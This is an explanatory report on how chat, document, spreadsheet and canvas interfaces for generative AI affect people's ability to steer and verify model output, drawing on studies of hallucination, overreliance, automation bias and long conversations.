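# Interfaces for generative AI and how they shape the checking of model output

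## The four interfaces and what overseeing an output involves

Generative AI systems produce text, tables, images or program code (the output) in response to a request (the prompt), which the user usually writes in ordinary language. The interface is the on-screen arrangement through which the user writes prompts and reads, changes and keeps outputs. Most present use involves one of four general kinds of interface, or interface paradigms. In a chat, prompts and outputs follow one another in a running conversation. In a document, the model writes or edits passages of a text that the user can also edit. In a spreadsheet or table, the model fills cells. On a freeform canvas, the user arranges and links boxes that contain outputs.

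The same model can run behind all four interfaces and make the same mistakes in each, but how easily a person can find and correct those mistakes depends on the interface. This work is called oversight, and it consists of steering and verification. Steering means directing or correcting the model to bring its output closer to what the user wants. Verification means checking whether an output is correct and rests on the right assumptions.

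### How a fluent output comes to be wrong

A language model stores, as numbers, patterns learned from a very large body of text about which words tend to follow which. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check the answer against facts unless the developers have added a search tool or a checking step. The model generates a wrong date the same way it generates a right one, and the text reads just as smoothly.

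Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. They got three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. They divide the plausible texts that a model could produce into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then consider a yes-or-no task: half the time the text comes from the valid training data, half the time it is a random member of E, and the question is whether it is valid. Any model can serve as a classifier for this task if one counts as valid every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The two error rates are then linked:

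model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at that threshold, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too, and no pattern in the data gives the right date away. If 20 per cent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, then by this argument the model should make errors on at least 20 per cent of all birthday facts.

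A model that always answered "I don't know" would not be subject to the bound, and developers do train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way models are tested. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

Models invent facts even when the user supplies the documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of known facts, which let him score answers automatically, and tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone may download) on them. Some questions were about things that were not in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of these questions, and other strong models fabricated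 answers to 5–7 per cent. With 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that he tested at that length exceeded 10 per cent. A model could do well on facts that were in the documents and still invent ones that were not. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and he did not test the closed commercial models that most office users have, so the exact rates may not apply to them. An earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), points out that in practice nobody can tell such a fabrication from a correct answer without checking it against the truth.

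Commercial models also name software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models did this, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions, and the lowest was about the same as the rate for the best model of 2024.

### Twenty contracts and four errors

In the contracts example, an invented case, a purchasing manager gives a model 20 supplier contracts. The model extracts five facts from each, for a total of 100 values: the supplier's name, the end date, the annual amount, the notice period and any clause on price increases. It then writes a one-page briefing with the total annual spending. Ninety-seven of the values are right. The other three are a wrong end date, an amount with the right figure in the wrong currency, and a price-increase clause that does not exist.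 The briefing's total also leaves out two of the contracts.

Three wrong values in 100 is a fair assumption. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, had five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, extract 26 fields from 24 real contracts that lawyers had labelled. Precision, the share of extracted answers that matched the lawyers' labels, was between 0.69 and 0.78. These figures overstate how often the models were wrong, because the scoring compared strings, and for some fields a correct answer in different words would have failed. The researchers also work for Onit, whose own extraction model performed best. Even with a generous allowance for both, some of the mismatches are likely to be real errors.

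The four errors call for different checks. To catch the wrong end date, the manager has to open the contract and find the clause on its term. A hasty comparison would miss the currency error, because the digits match. The invented clause takes the most work to catch, because no passage shows that a clause is missing and the manager must search the whole contract. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which tested six models on masked parts of contracts, suggests that models combine expectations from standard contract language with what the particular contract provides. All six models missed the same five contracts, where the masked clauses reversed a conventional market or legal default. An invented price-increase clause would probably resemble the one such contracts usually have, so it may look entirely normal. The total can be wrong even when every cell that feeds it is correct. Roig calls this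 kind of failure aggregation and distinguishes it from fabrication, because it can come from missed documents or bad arithmetic.

Spot checks help less than one might expect. If the manager checks ten of the 100 values at random, the chance of missing all three wrong ones is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 73 per cent, and ten correct values in a row make the rest look safe. Something similar seems to happen with references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for references that match no known publication. In the archive PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.02 points. The study's plausible explanation is that models supply a mix of real and invented references and that authors adopt some of them without fully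 checking them. At two minutes a value, a full check of the contracts table would take the manager three hours and 20 minutes. Whether people think such a check is worth the time is a separate question.

After finding errors, the manager still has to steer the model to correct them, which can introduce new ones. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) notes that asking a model to edit one part of an output often leads it to alter other parts that should have stayed the same, so the manager has more to verify after each correction. Steering also starts before any errors appear, because the manager has to clarify the request. For example, "end date" could mean the end of the first term or the end after an automatic renewal. If the manager doesn't specify which, the model's output will rest on one reading or the other, and a whole column of 20 dates may match the contracts but still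 be useless for the manager's purpose.

### Pointing, describing and the three gulfs

Designers worried about the gap between what a person wants and what a computer does long before language models. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman tried to explain why some programs delighted their users while most were only grudgingly accepted. He credited direct manipulation, in which the object the user cares about stays visible and the user acts on it by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. His favourite example was driving, since nobody would want to steer a car by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then another command to see where the car had gone. His software examples included full-page text editors, the early spreadsheet VisiCalc and a system for zooming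 around a space of pictures and data, which are recognisable ancestors of the document, the spreadsheet and the canvas.

Two years later, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) developed a theory of direct manipulation in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. They contrast conversational interfaces, where users describe what should happen in a world they cannot see, with model-world interfaces, where users act on the objects themselves. People in a conversation can refer to what someone said earlier, but they cannot operate on it. In *Direct manipulation*, a comment on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observe that model-world interfaces lead users to think of a tool, while natural-language interfaces lead them to think of an assistant or co-worker.

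Hutchins and colleagues also describe two gulfs, now usually credited to Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting the system to do what one wants through the actions it accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of judging, from what the system displays, what it did and whether the goal has been reached. In their example, someone wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises but has a gauge that shows only the current level, so they must watch the gauge over time and work out the rate in their head. A gauge for the rate would remove that work, although the first gauge already provided the information needed to calculate it. The briefing in the contracts example is like the level gauge. It gives a total, but the manager needs to know whether all 20 contracts are in it. A line reading "18 of 20 contracts included" would have made the error obvious.

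Language models shift the balance between the two gulfs. According to Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, they narrow the gulf of execution, since a person can state a goal in plain words and skip the menus and commands, but they may widen the gulf of evaluation, since the output is open-ended and varies from one run to the next. The paper adds a third gulf, which comes before the other two. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. It consists of three gaps:

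- The capability gap is not knowing what the task should be, given what the model can do. The manager may not know whether the model can reconcile a contract with a later amendment.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to put the request. Small changes of wording can produce quite different outputs.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the result, and so having nothing definite to judge it by.

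The intentionality gap directly affects how people check output. Someone who drafts a briefing by hand decides along the way what belongs in it, but someone who types "write a briefing" gets a finished page with no steps of their own to compare it against. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to rely too much on the model. This is a hypothesis based on cognitive science and an analysis of three existing interfaces, and they did not measure it in users. A May 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design problem.

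Pointing does not solve all of these problems. Hutchins and colleagues warned that direct manipulation handles repetition badly, has trouble distinguishing one object from a class of objects, and relies on the user's hand for precision. A user can write "Convert every amount to euros" in a prompt, but making the same change with a mouse could take up to 20 separate edits. A good interface also does not make up for ignorance of the subject. A manager who does not know what a notice period is will not spot a wrong one, however clearly the screen shows it.

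Masson and colleagues tested one way of combining the two styles. Their system let people select a word, a line of code or a shape and then type a prompt that applied only to the selection. It also had an undo function and turned earlier prompts into reusable buttons. Participants who edited text, code and vector images with it were 50 per cent faster and 25 per cent more successful than with the ChatGPT of 2023. They also used half as many prompts, which were 72 per cent shorter. The advantage was in specific, localised edits. These results are good evidence about steering but little evidence about verification, because people have to find a faulty word before they can select it.

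### Four properties that set the paradigms apart

*Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter, points out that neither Shneiderman nor Hutchins and his co-authors defined the "object of interest" that direct manipulation is supposed to keep visible. In the contracts example, it could be a single amount, one supplier's row, the whole table or the briefing. In practice, each paradigm's object of interest is whatever it treats as one output, and three other properties go with that choice.

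| Paradigm | Unit of output | Does it persist? | Can the user point at a part? | How are outputs arranged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A turn (one reply) | In the history only; a revision arrives as a new turn | Mostly not; the user describes the part in words | By time |
| Document | A passage | Yes, in one current text that edits change in place | Yes, by selecting words or paragraphs | In reading order |
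| Spreadsheet or table | A cell | Yes, at a fixed address until someone edits or recomputes it | Yes, by cell, row or column | By row and column |
| Freeform canvas | A node (a box that holds a prompt or an output) | Usually, where the user put it | Yes, by selecting, moving or linking boxes | By position, which the user can choose |

The unit determines how much a user has to take in at once. In a chat the 100 values may arrive as a single reply, and in a spreadsheet as 100 separate cells. Persistence and arrangement determine whether an earlier output is readily available for comparison. *Protosampling* (2026), which compares interfaces for making media, notes that a chat orders its outputs by time and so pushes older ones out of view, though how much this counts against chat is disputed. It also shows that a canvas does not guarantee persistence, because some tools that chain nodes into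 a workflow clear their outputs and regenerate them on every run. Position on a canvas can also carry information that the other interfaces cannot. *CanvasObs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that grouping, alignment and closeness mean something to users beyond the content of the items, so a manager might put the doubtful contracts in one corner instead of labelling them.

Real products mix the four interfaces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the split-screen layout that Claude Artifacts and ChatGPT Canvas made popular, with the conversation on the left and an artifact on the right. An artifact is a document, program or other product that the model makes and the system keeps outside the conversation. The user can edit it by hand or ask for changes in the chat, and can return to earlier versions. (The "canvas" in ChatGPT Canvas is this side panel, not an open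 plane for arranging boxes.) People also mix interfaces as they work. In the field study *Conversations in Space* (2026), 24 people spent five days with a chat system that added branches, a timeline and a freeform canvas. They used the spatial features for some purposes and linear chat for others, and had some trouble switching between the views.

In a mixed product, the purchasing manager would type the request in a chat, see the 100 values in a table beside it and read the briefing as a document. Three of the errors would be in table cells and the fourth in a sentence. Only someone who compared the briefing with the table would notice that the total left out two contracts.

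## Why people check or accept an output, and how this is measured

A full check of the contracts table would take the purchasing manager three hours and 20 minutes, and 97 of the 100 comparisons would find no error. A manager may skip it out of carelessness or too much trust, or after deciding that other work matters more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain overreliance (accepting a wrong output) as a decision of this last kind. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the value they place on a right answer, often without being aware of it, and accept the output when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

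### Checking as a decision with costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out their account in words, but a short formula captures its core. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error stays in, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an extracted value has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, and an error that stays in costs $500. The check is then worth 0.03 × 0.8 × $500, or $12. An employee whose time costs $60 an hour therefore skips a 15-minute check, which costs $15, but does a two-minute check, which costs $2.

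By this arithmetic the manager should check the whole table, because 100 two-minute checks cost $200 and are worth $1,200. But if L, the company's loss from a wrong value, were less than about $83, the checks would cost more than they save. The manager may also weigh this differently from the company, since the manager spends the time and the company bears most of the loss.

An interface can change c, for instance by opening the contract at the right clause when the manager clicks on a cell. It can also change d, since the currency error is easier to catch if the cell shows the currency next to the matching line of the contract than if it shows only digits. InkSync, an experimental text editor, also acts on d by warning the user when a suggested edit contains new information.

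Users don't know p, so they act on an estimate, which an interface can also change. Uncertainty marks are meant to do this by showing where the model is more likely to be wrong. A spot check can also lower the estimate. After ten right values in a row, the manager may put the chance of an error at 1 per cent instead of 3. A check then seems to be worth only $4, so a five-minute check that costs $5 doesn't seem worth doing, though it would be worthwhile at the true rate.

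Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. In each trial, a participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the one the path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, either as a highlighted path on the maze or as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path in the explanation went through a wall.

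The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, presumably because people could solve the maze about as easily as they could follow the path, and it made no clear difference in medium mazes. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions for the same route took more effort to follow and did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In an exploratory version seen by only 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and average overreliance fell to zero.

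The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is the most useful result for interface design, because both gave the same information and differed only in the effort needed to use it. It may also explain why earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help. In one of them, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much work as making the estimate alone. But the mazes are a favourable case, because the researchers made sure that every explanation of a wrong suggestion contained a visible mistake. A language model can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer, which is easy to read but has a low d.

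### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

The formula assumes that people weigh their options before accepting an output, but sometimes they don't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about it in 1996. Someone with this bias may follow a wrong output despite clearly visible evidence against it, or may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A manager makes the second kind of error by reading the briefing's total without wondering whether it includes all 20 contracts.

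In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands a limited task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 outside the brain.

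Their preprint reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants had to answer on their own. Others could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

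Participants with access consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference between the two conditions had a Cohen's h, a standardised measure of the gap between two proportions, of 0.81, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for each correct answer and feedback after each question. Both changes affected overall performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or had lower fluid intelligence were more likely to follow the chatbot.

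In the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, Orland (2026) reports that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. If these figures cover only the trials in which participants chose to consult the chatbot, they leave out people who distrusted it from the start and may overstate how readily people accept faulty reasoning.

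Accuracy that rises and falls with the chatbot's is only limited evidence of surrender, because the same pattern would appear if people had sensibly concluded that the chatbot was usually right and that a puzzle in an experiment wasn't worth much effort. The third experiment is harder to explain purely as people weighing effort against reward, since payment and feedback should have made checking worthwhile. Even there, the two positions are closer than their terms suggest. Vasconcelos and colleagues claim that higher rewards reduce overreliance, which is compatible with some of it remaining, and Shaw and Nave write that incentives and feedback may partly weaken surrender. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents System 3 as being as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but scores on puzzle questions can't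 establish that.

### Knowing when to doubt

To use the formula, people have to judge how likely they are to notice a mistake. That requires metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to decide what to do next. Lev Tankelevitch and colleagues argued in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024) that working with these systems demands a lot of metacognition. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw on that work in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, pointing out that users have to formulate prompts, make sense of the answers and keep track of the context while also doing the task itself. This is hardest for novices, who may have no basis for evaluating a fluent, technical-sounding answer and can therefore misjudge both p and d.

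A 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected examples of how knowledge workers think critically when they use generative AI for different tasks. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) summarises the survey's main result, which is that workers with more confidence in the AI did less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves did more. This fits the formula, since confidence in the AI means a low estimate of p and confidence in oneself means a high estimate of d. But the survey relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking, and the association it found does not establish cause. Workers may have felt most confident in the AI on easy tasks, which need less critical thinking.

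Liu and colleagues observed behaviour directly. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, who worked on their own computers with a chat system based on GPT-4. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers to three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking.
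- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's summary contained 11 small changes of fact, for example that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had particulates.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's recommendations contained 20 errors that a web search could expose, such as wrong admission prices.

In the survival task, people did worse with the chatbot than without it. In the logs from the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance, who kept many of the chatbot's errors, typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task page before turning to the chatbot. These patterns are correlations, and frequent pasting can be a sign of haste or low motivation as well as trust.

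Nine participants with high overreliance in the survival task doubted the chatbot's ranking but still went along with it. They paused over the ranking and wrote follow-up questions, including "But there is no air on the moon?" One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues call this monitoring without control, because these people sensed a problem but didn't look for outside evidence. That is a little harsh, since the task didn't allow outside sources and their only alternative was to trust their own judgement over the chatbot's. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a common kind of bad check. It takes a few seconds, so c is tiny, but d was close to zero here because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors. Ordinary chatbots do sometimes correct themselves when a user objects.

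### Checking against a deadline

The formula applies to one check at a time, but a deadline limits how many checks a person can make. With an hour before a meeting, the manager can check only 30 of the 100 values, even if checking the other 70 would also be worthwhile. If the manager picks the 30 at random, they will include, on average, 0.9 of the three wrong values. Starting with the largest amounts and the earliest end dates would be better, because errors there would do the most harm.

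Zhi and colleagues ran an experiment with 393 people recruited online to study how time limits affect work with a chatbot. Participants played city councillors who had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. They read seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Half had ten minutes, which pilot participants had found too short, and half had 30. Participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, loaded with all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

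| When the chatbot was available | Average essay score with 10 minutes | Average essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start got the highest essay scores. With 30 minutes, the order was reversed. The effect of access timing clearly depended on the time available, but the evidence for differences between individual conditions is weaker. In the ten-minute group, only the comparisons with last-third access were significant, so the experiment didn't establish that early access beats having no chatbot. In the 30-minute group, no difference in essay scores between individual conditions was significant, so the apparent harm from early access is only a trend.

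The experiment measured how well people reasoned and included no planted errors. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests and pilots in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. The results still bear on verification, because people have to open the sources to check an output against them. People who haven't read a source and can't remember its contents are also less likely to notice when a summary is wrong. In the 30-minute group, people with continuous access to the chatbot viewed an average of 2.42 documents while they wrote, compared with 3.63 for people without it. Afterwards, they recalled the main ideas of significantly fewer documents (a score of 2.03 out of seven, against 2.99). They also judged the trustworthiness of significantly fewer documents correctly (34 per cent, against 44 per cent).

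### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes the user think before accepting an output. The software might ask for the user's own answer first, or make the user wait before it shows the AI's explanation. Written challenges to the model's choices, shown beside the rows of a table, are similar but milder, because the user can ignore them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing functions as a way of changing how much time or effort people save by not checking. Suppose the manager can't press the accept button for two minutes after a value appears. Skipping the check no longer saves those two minutes, so using them to look at the contract takes no extra time. The manager may still spend them on something else.

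In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, forcing functions reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI suggestions, but also of right ones, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to accept suggestions. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This is a serious practical objection, because people can switch off a feature that annoys them or move to another product. Liu and colleagues also list extra mental effort and the risk that users will reject good outputs as drawbacks of these designs.

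In one condition of the access-timing experiment, people had to work alone for two-thirds of the time before they could use the chatbot, which is a strong form of forcing. When they had 30 minutes in total, the delay did not lower essay scores, and it made the essays less one-sided than those of people who never had the chatbot. The average gap between the number of arguments on each side was 3.42, compared with 4.41. Eight of the 48 people in this condition had written only arguments against the company's offer before the chatbot became available, and they then added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that also appeared in its answers. When people had ten minutes in total, the same delay produced the lowest scores of all, and 38 per cent of the participants reported making little or no use of the chatbot in the roughly three minutes left. A forced delay therefore seems a poor choice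 for someone with a deadline, and Zhi and colleagues add that it might frustrate people who want quick help with routine tasks.

Liu and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when their behaviour looks risky. If someone keeps pasting long passages, for example, the software could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text. If someone keeps sending similar prompts, it could ask questions for a while instead of answering directly. This would spare careful users most of the annoyance, but they haven't tested it, and they acknowledge they don't yet have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour.

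### Counting the errors that people catch

To measure how well people check outputs, researchers need to know which ones are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They can then calculate the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the user catches. If users must either accept or reject each output, the overreliance rate is the remaining share, so a user who catches 30 per cent of the wrong outputs has an overreliance rate of 70 per cent.

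The detection rate needs to be read alongside the wrongful rejection rate, which is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. Someone who rejected every output would catch every error but be useless as a checker. Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, each review 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each accepts 88.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 70 | 78 |
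| Wrong suggestions accepted | 18 | 10 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 88% | 88% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 50% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Ben caught five times as many errors as Anna and rejected far fewer good suggestions. Anna would have done about as well by rejecting 12 suggestions at random, which would have caught 2.4 errors on average. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think they were equally careful.

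Planted errors also have problems as a measure of checking. With three wrong values in a table, a person's detection rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so a researcher needs either many participants or more errors, and more errors make the test less like real work. In the main maze experiments, a fifth of the suggestions were wrong, and people who keep finding mistakes may check harder than they would if only 3 per cent were wrong. Guessing also distorts the results, because a person who chooses at random will match a wrong suggestion 50 per cent of the time when there are two options and 25 per cent of the time when there are four. The lower rate was one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits.

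Studies also need to define carefully what counts as catching an error. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the planted errors survived in each participant's finished summary or itinerary. Someone who wrote a very short summary could leave out most of the 11 errors without noticing any of them. In other tasks, a user may detect an error but fail to correct it, as when the manager sees that an end date is wrong and replaces it with another wrong date. In both cases, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the user noticed the error.

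Companies can collect acceptance rates, users' confidence and users' preferences much more easily than detection rates, but none of them measures oversight. An acceptance rate can rise because the model has improved or because users have stopped reading. It may be useful for other purposes, since Liu and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of AI suggestions predicted programmers' perceived productivity better than other measures did. Confidence is unreliable because, in Shaw and Nave's experiments, consulting the chatbot made people more confident even when its answer was wrong. In the study by Zhi and colleagues, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the access-timing conditions, although their essay and recall scores did. Users may also prefer a design that leads them to make worse decisions, as participants in the forcing-function experiment did.

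## Chat: instructions and answers in one running text

Chat users need only a text box, and they can type almost any request into it. The format affects oversight because the user reads the same running text of requests and answers that the model works from.

### How a chat produces an answer

The chat software keeps a transcript of the conversation. When the user sends a message, the software adds it to the end of the transcript and passes the whole text to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and the contents of any attached files. This combined text is the model's context. The model generates a reply from it, and the software adds the reply to the transcript. When the user sends another message, the software sends everything again, including the previous reply and the new message.

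Only this text carries over from one turn to the next. The context has a maximum length, so in a very long conversation the software has to drop or summarise the oldest parts, and the user may not notice.

When a user corrects an answer, the software adds the correction as a new message and leaves the earlier answer unchanged. If the purchasing manager writes "the seventh contract ends in June, not March", the model then receives a text that contains both dates. The next reply usually follows the correction, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this. If the first reply relied on a guess about what the user meant, that guess also stays in the context, and later replies tend to fit it.

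### The contracts table in a chat

Suppose the manager attaches the 20 contracts, asks for the five facts from each and a one-page briefing, and gets everything in a single reply. Of the four errors, only the wrong total is visible in the chat. The reply contains the 20 annual amounts, so the manager can add them up and see that the total doesn't match, though the manager's own sum would still include the amount in the wrong currency. The other three errors look like correct values. To find them, the manager has to open the contracts, and a plain chat reply has no link from a value to the clause it came from. If the manager asks for the briefing several messages after the table, even the wrong total is harder to spot, because the amounts have scrolled off the screen.

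Suppose the manager finds the wrong end date and asks for a correction. The model writes out the table and the briefing again. The date is now right, but the model has also regenerated the other 99 values, and the reply doesn't mark what has changed. Masson and colleagues noted that a request to edit one part often alters others. To rule this out, the manager has to compare 99 pairs of values across the two replies, which takes more than eight minutes at five seconds a pair.

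The model may instead reply with only the corrected row. This is quicker to check, but no single message contains the current table, so the manager has to piece it together from the original and the later corrections.

After five full revisions, the transcript holds six tables with 600 values, of which 100 are current. Someone who scrolls up to copy the table can easily take an old one. The model can make a similar mistake if the manager asks which contracts end this year. Its answer may include a date the manager corrected four messages earlier, because the old date is still in the context. If the first reply took "end date" to mean the end of the first term, this answer will probably do the same, and by then the manager may have forgotten that the phrase could mean something else.

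### What goes wrong in long conversations

For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing a short program or a database query, and split the instructions into parts. A simulated user then revealed the parts over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39 per cent lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. Most of the loss came from unreliability, meaning that a model would do well in one run of a task and badly in another. The models did nearly as well when all the parts came in a single message as they did with the original wording, so the splitting alone doesn't explain the loss. They tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on that answer after later messages had made it out of date.

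Many people use chat this way, giving the model instructions in pieces as they work out what they want. A manager might explain only in the fourth message that "end date" means the date after automatic renewal. The 39 per cent figure applies to models of 2025 and earlier, though, and shouldn't be taken as a rate for current ones. The simulated users also couldn't give up on the conversation and start a new one, as an exasperated person might.

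Long conversations are hard on the user too. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with the help of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The paper draws on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes two demands on a person's limited working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, while extraneous load comes from the way information reaches the person, for example when it is scattered, badly timed or irrelevant.

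They estimated both from the transcripts. They divided the valuation into a hierarchy of subtasks, which 87 other finance professionals reviewed and corrected. Then they identified which subtasks each message touched on and how far the model's reply strayed from what the user was working on. If someone asks how to project cash flows and the reply discusses how to choose comparable companies, the reply is still about valuation but adds to the estimated extraneous load. The researchers call these estimates proxies because they didn't ask participants how overloaded they felt or take physiological measurements.

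The analysis covered 1,178 participant-subtask pairs. People who used more of the model's content in their reports tended to produce better work (a coefficient of about 0.32 to 0.35). Higher extraneous load was associated with worse work (about −0.47 to −0.49), roughly three times as strongly as intrinsic load was (about −0.15). The strongest predictor of a decline was the model switching to a subtask that the user hadn't raised. Less experienced professionals gained more from the model's content, but the quality of their work also fell more with extraneous load.

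The management scholar Ethan Mollick brought this study to a wider audience in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, an essay on One Useful Thing. He describes people overwhelmed by walls of text and by offers to pursue new topics, and concludes that the interface seemed to be the obstacle, not the work. He adds that messy conversations stayed messy because the user and the model kept adding to each other's disorder.

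The findings fit the first half of this account well, but the rest goes beyond them. Lepine and colleagues found that each side's disorder mostly persisted by itself. A disorganised prompt made the next reply slightly worse, but they found no reliable effect of a disorganised reply on the next prompt. Harder work was also separately, though less strongly, associated with poor results. Most importantly, the main analysis relates differences within chat conversations to the quality of the work, and does not compare chat with another interface. A model that wrote and digressed as much in the margin of a document might overload people too. Mollick acknowledges that GPT-4o is obsolete but doubts that much has changed, because newer models also produce walls of text. That is his impression rather than a measurement, though many users would probably share it.

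### Repairs that keep the chat

Many chat products let the user edit an earlier message. The software then removes everything after that message from the context and generates a new reply. If the manager edits the first request to define "end date", the old reading disappears from the context, whereas a later correction would leave it there. Starting a new chat with one complete request also removes it. The single-message result from Laban and colleagues suggests that both methods should work better than a string of corrections, but this is an inference because their simulated users didn't edit messages.

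But the edit also discards whatever came later, including corrections that the manager still wants. Some systems keep the abandoned continuation as a separate branch. Either way, the model generates the whole output again, so the manager has to recheck it from the start. A side panel that holds the current artifact stops the latest version from getting buried, but it doesn't clear old assumptions out of the conversation.

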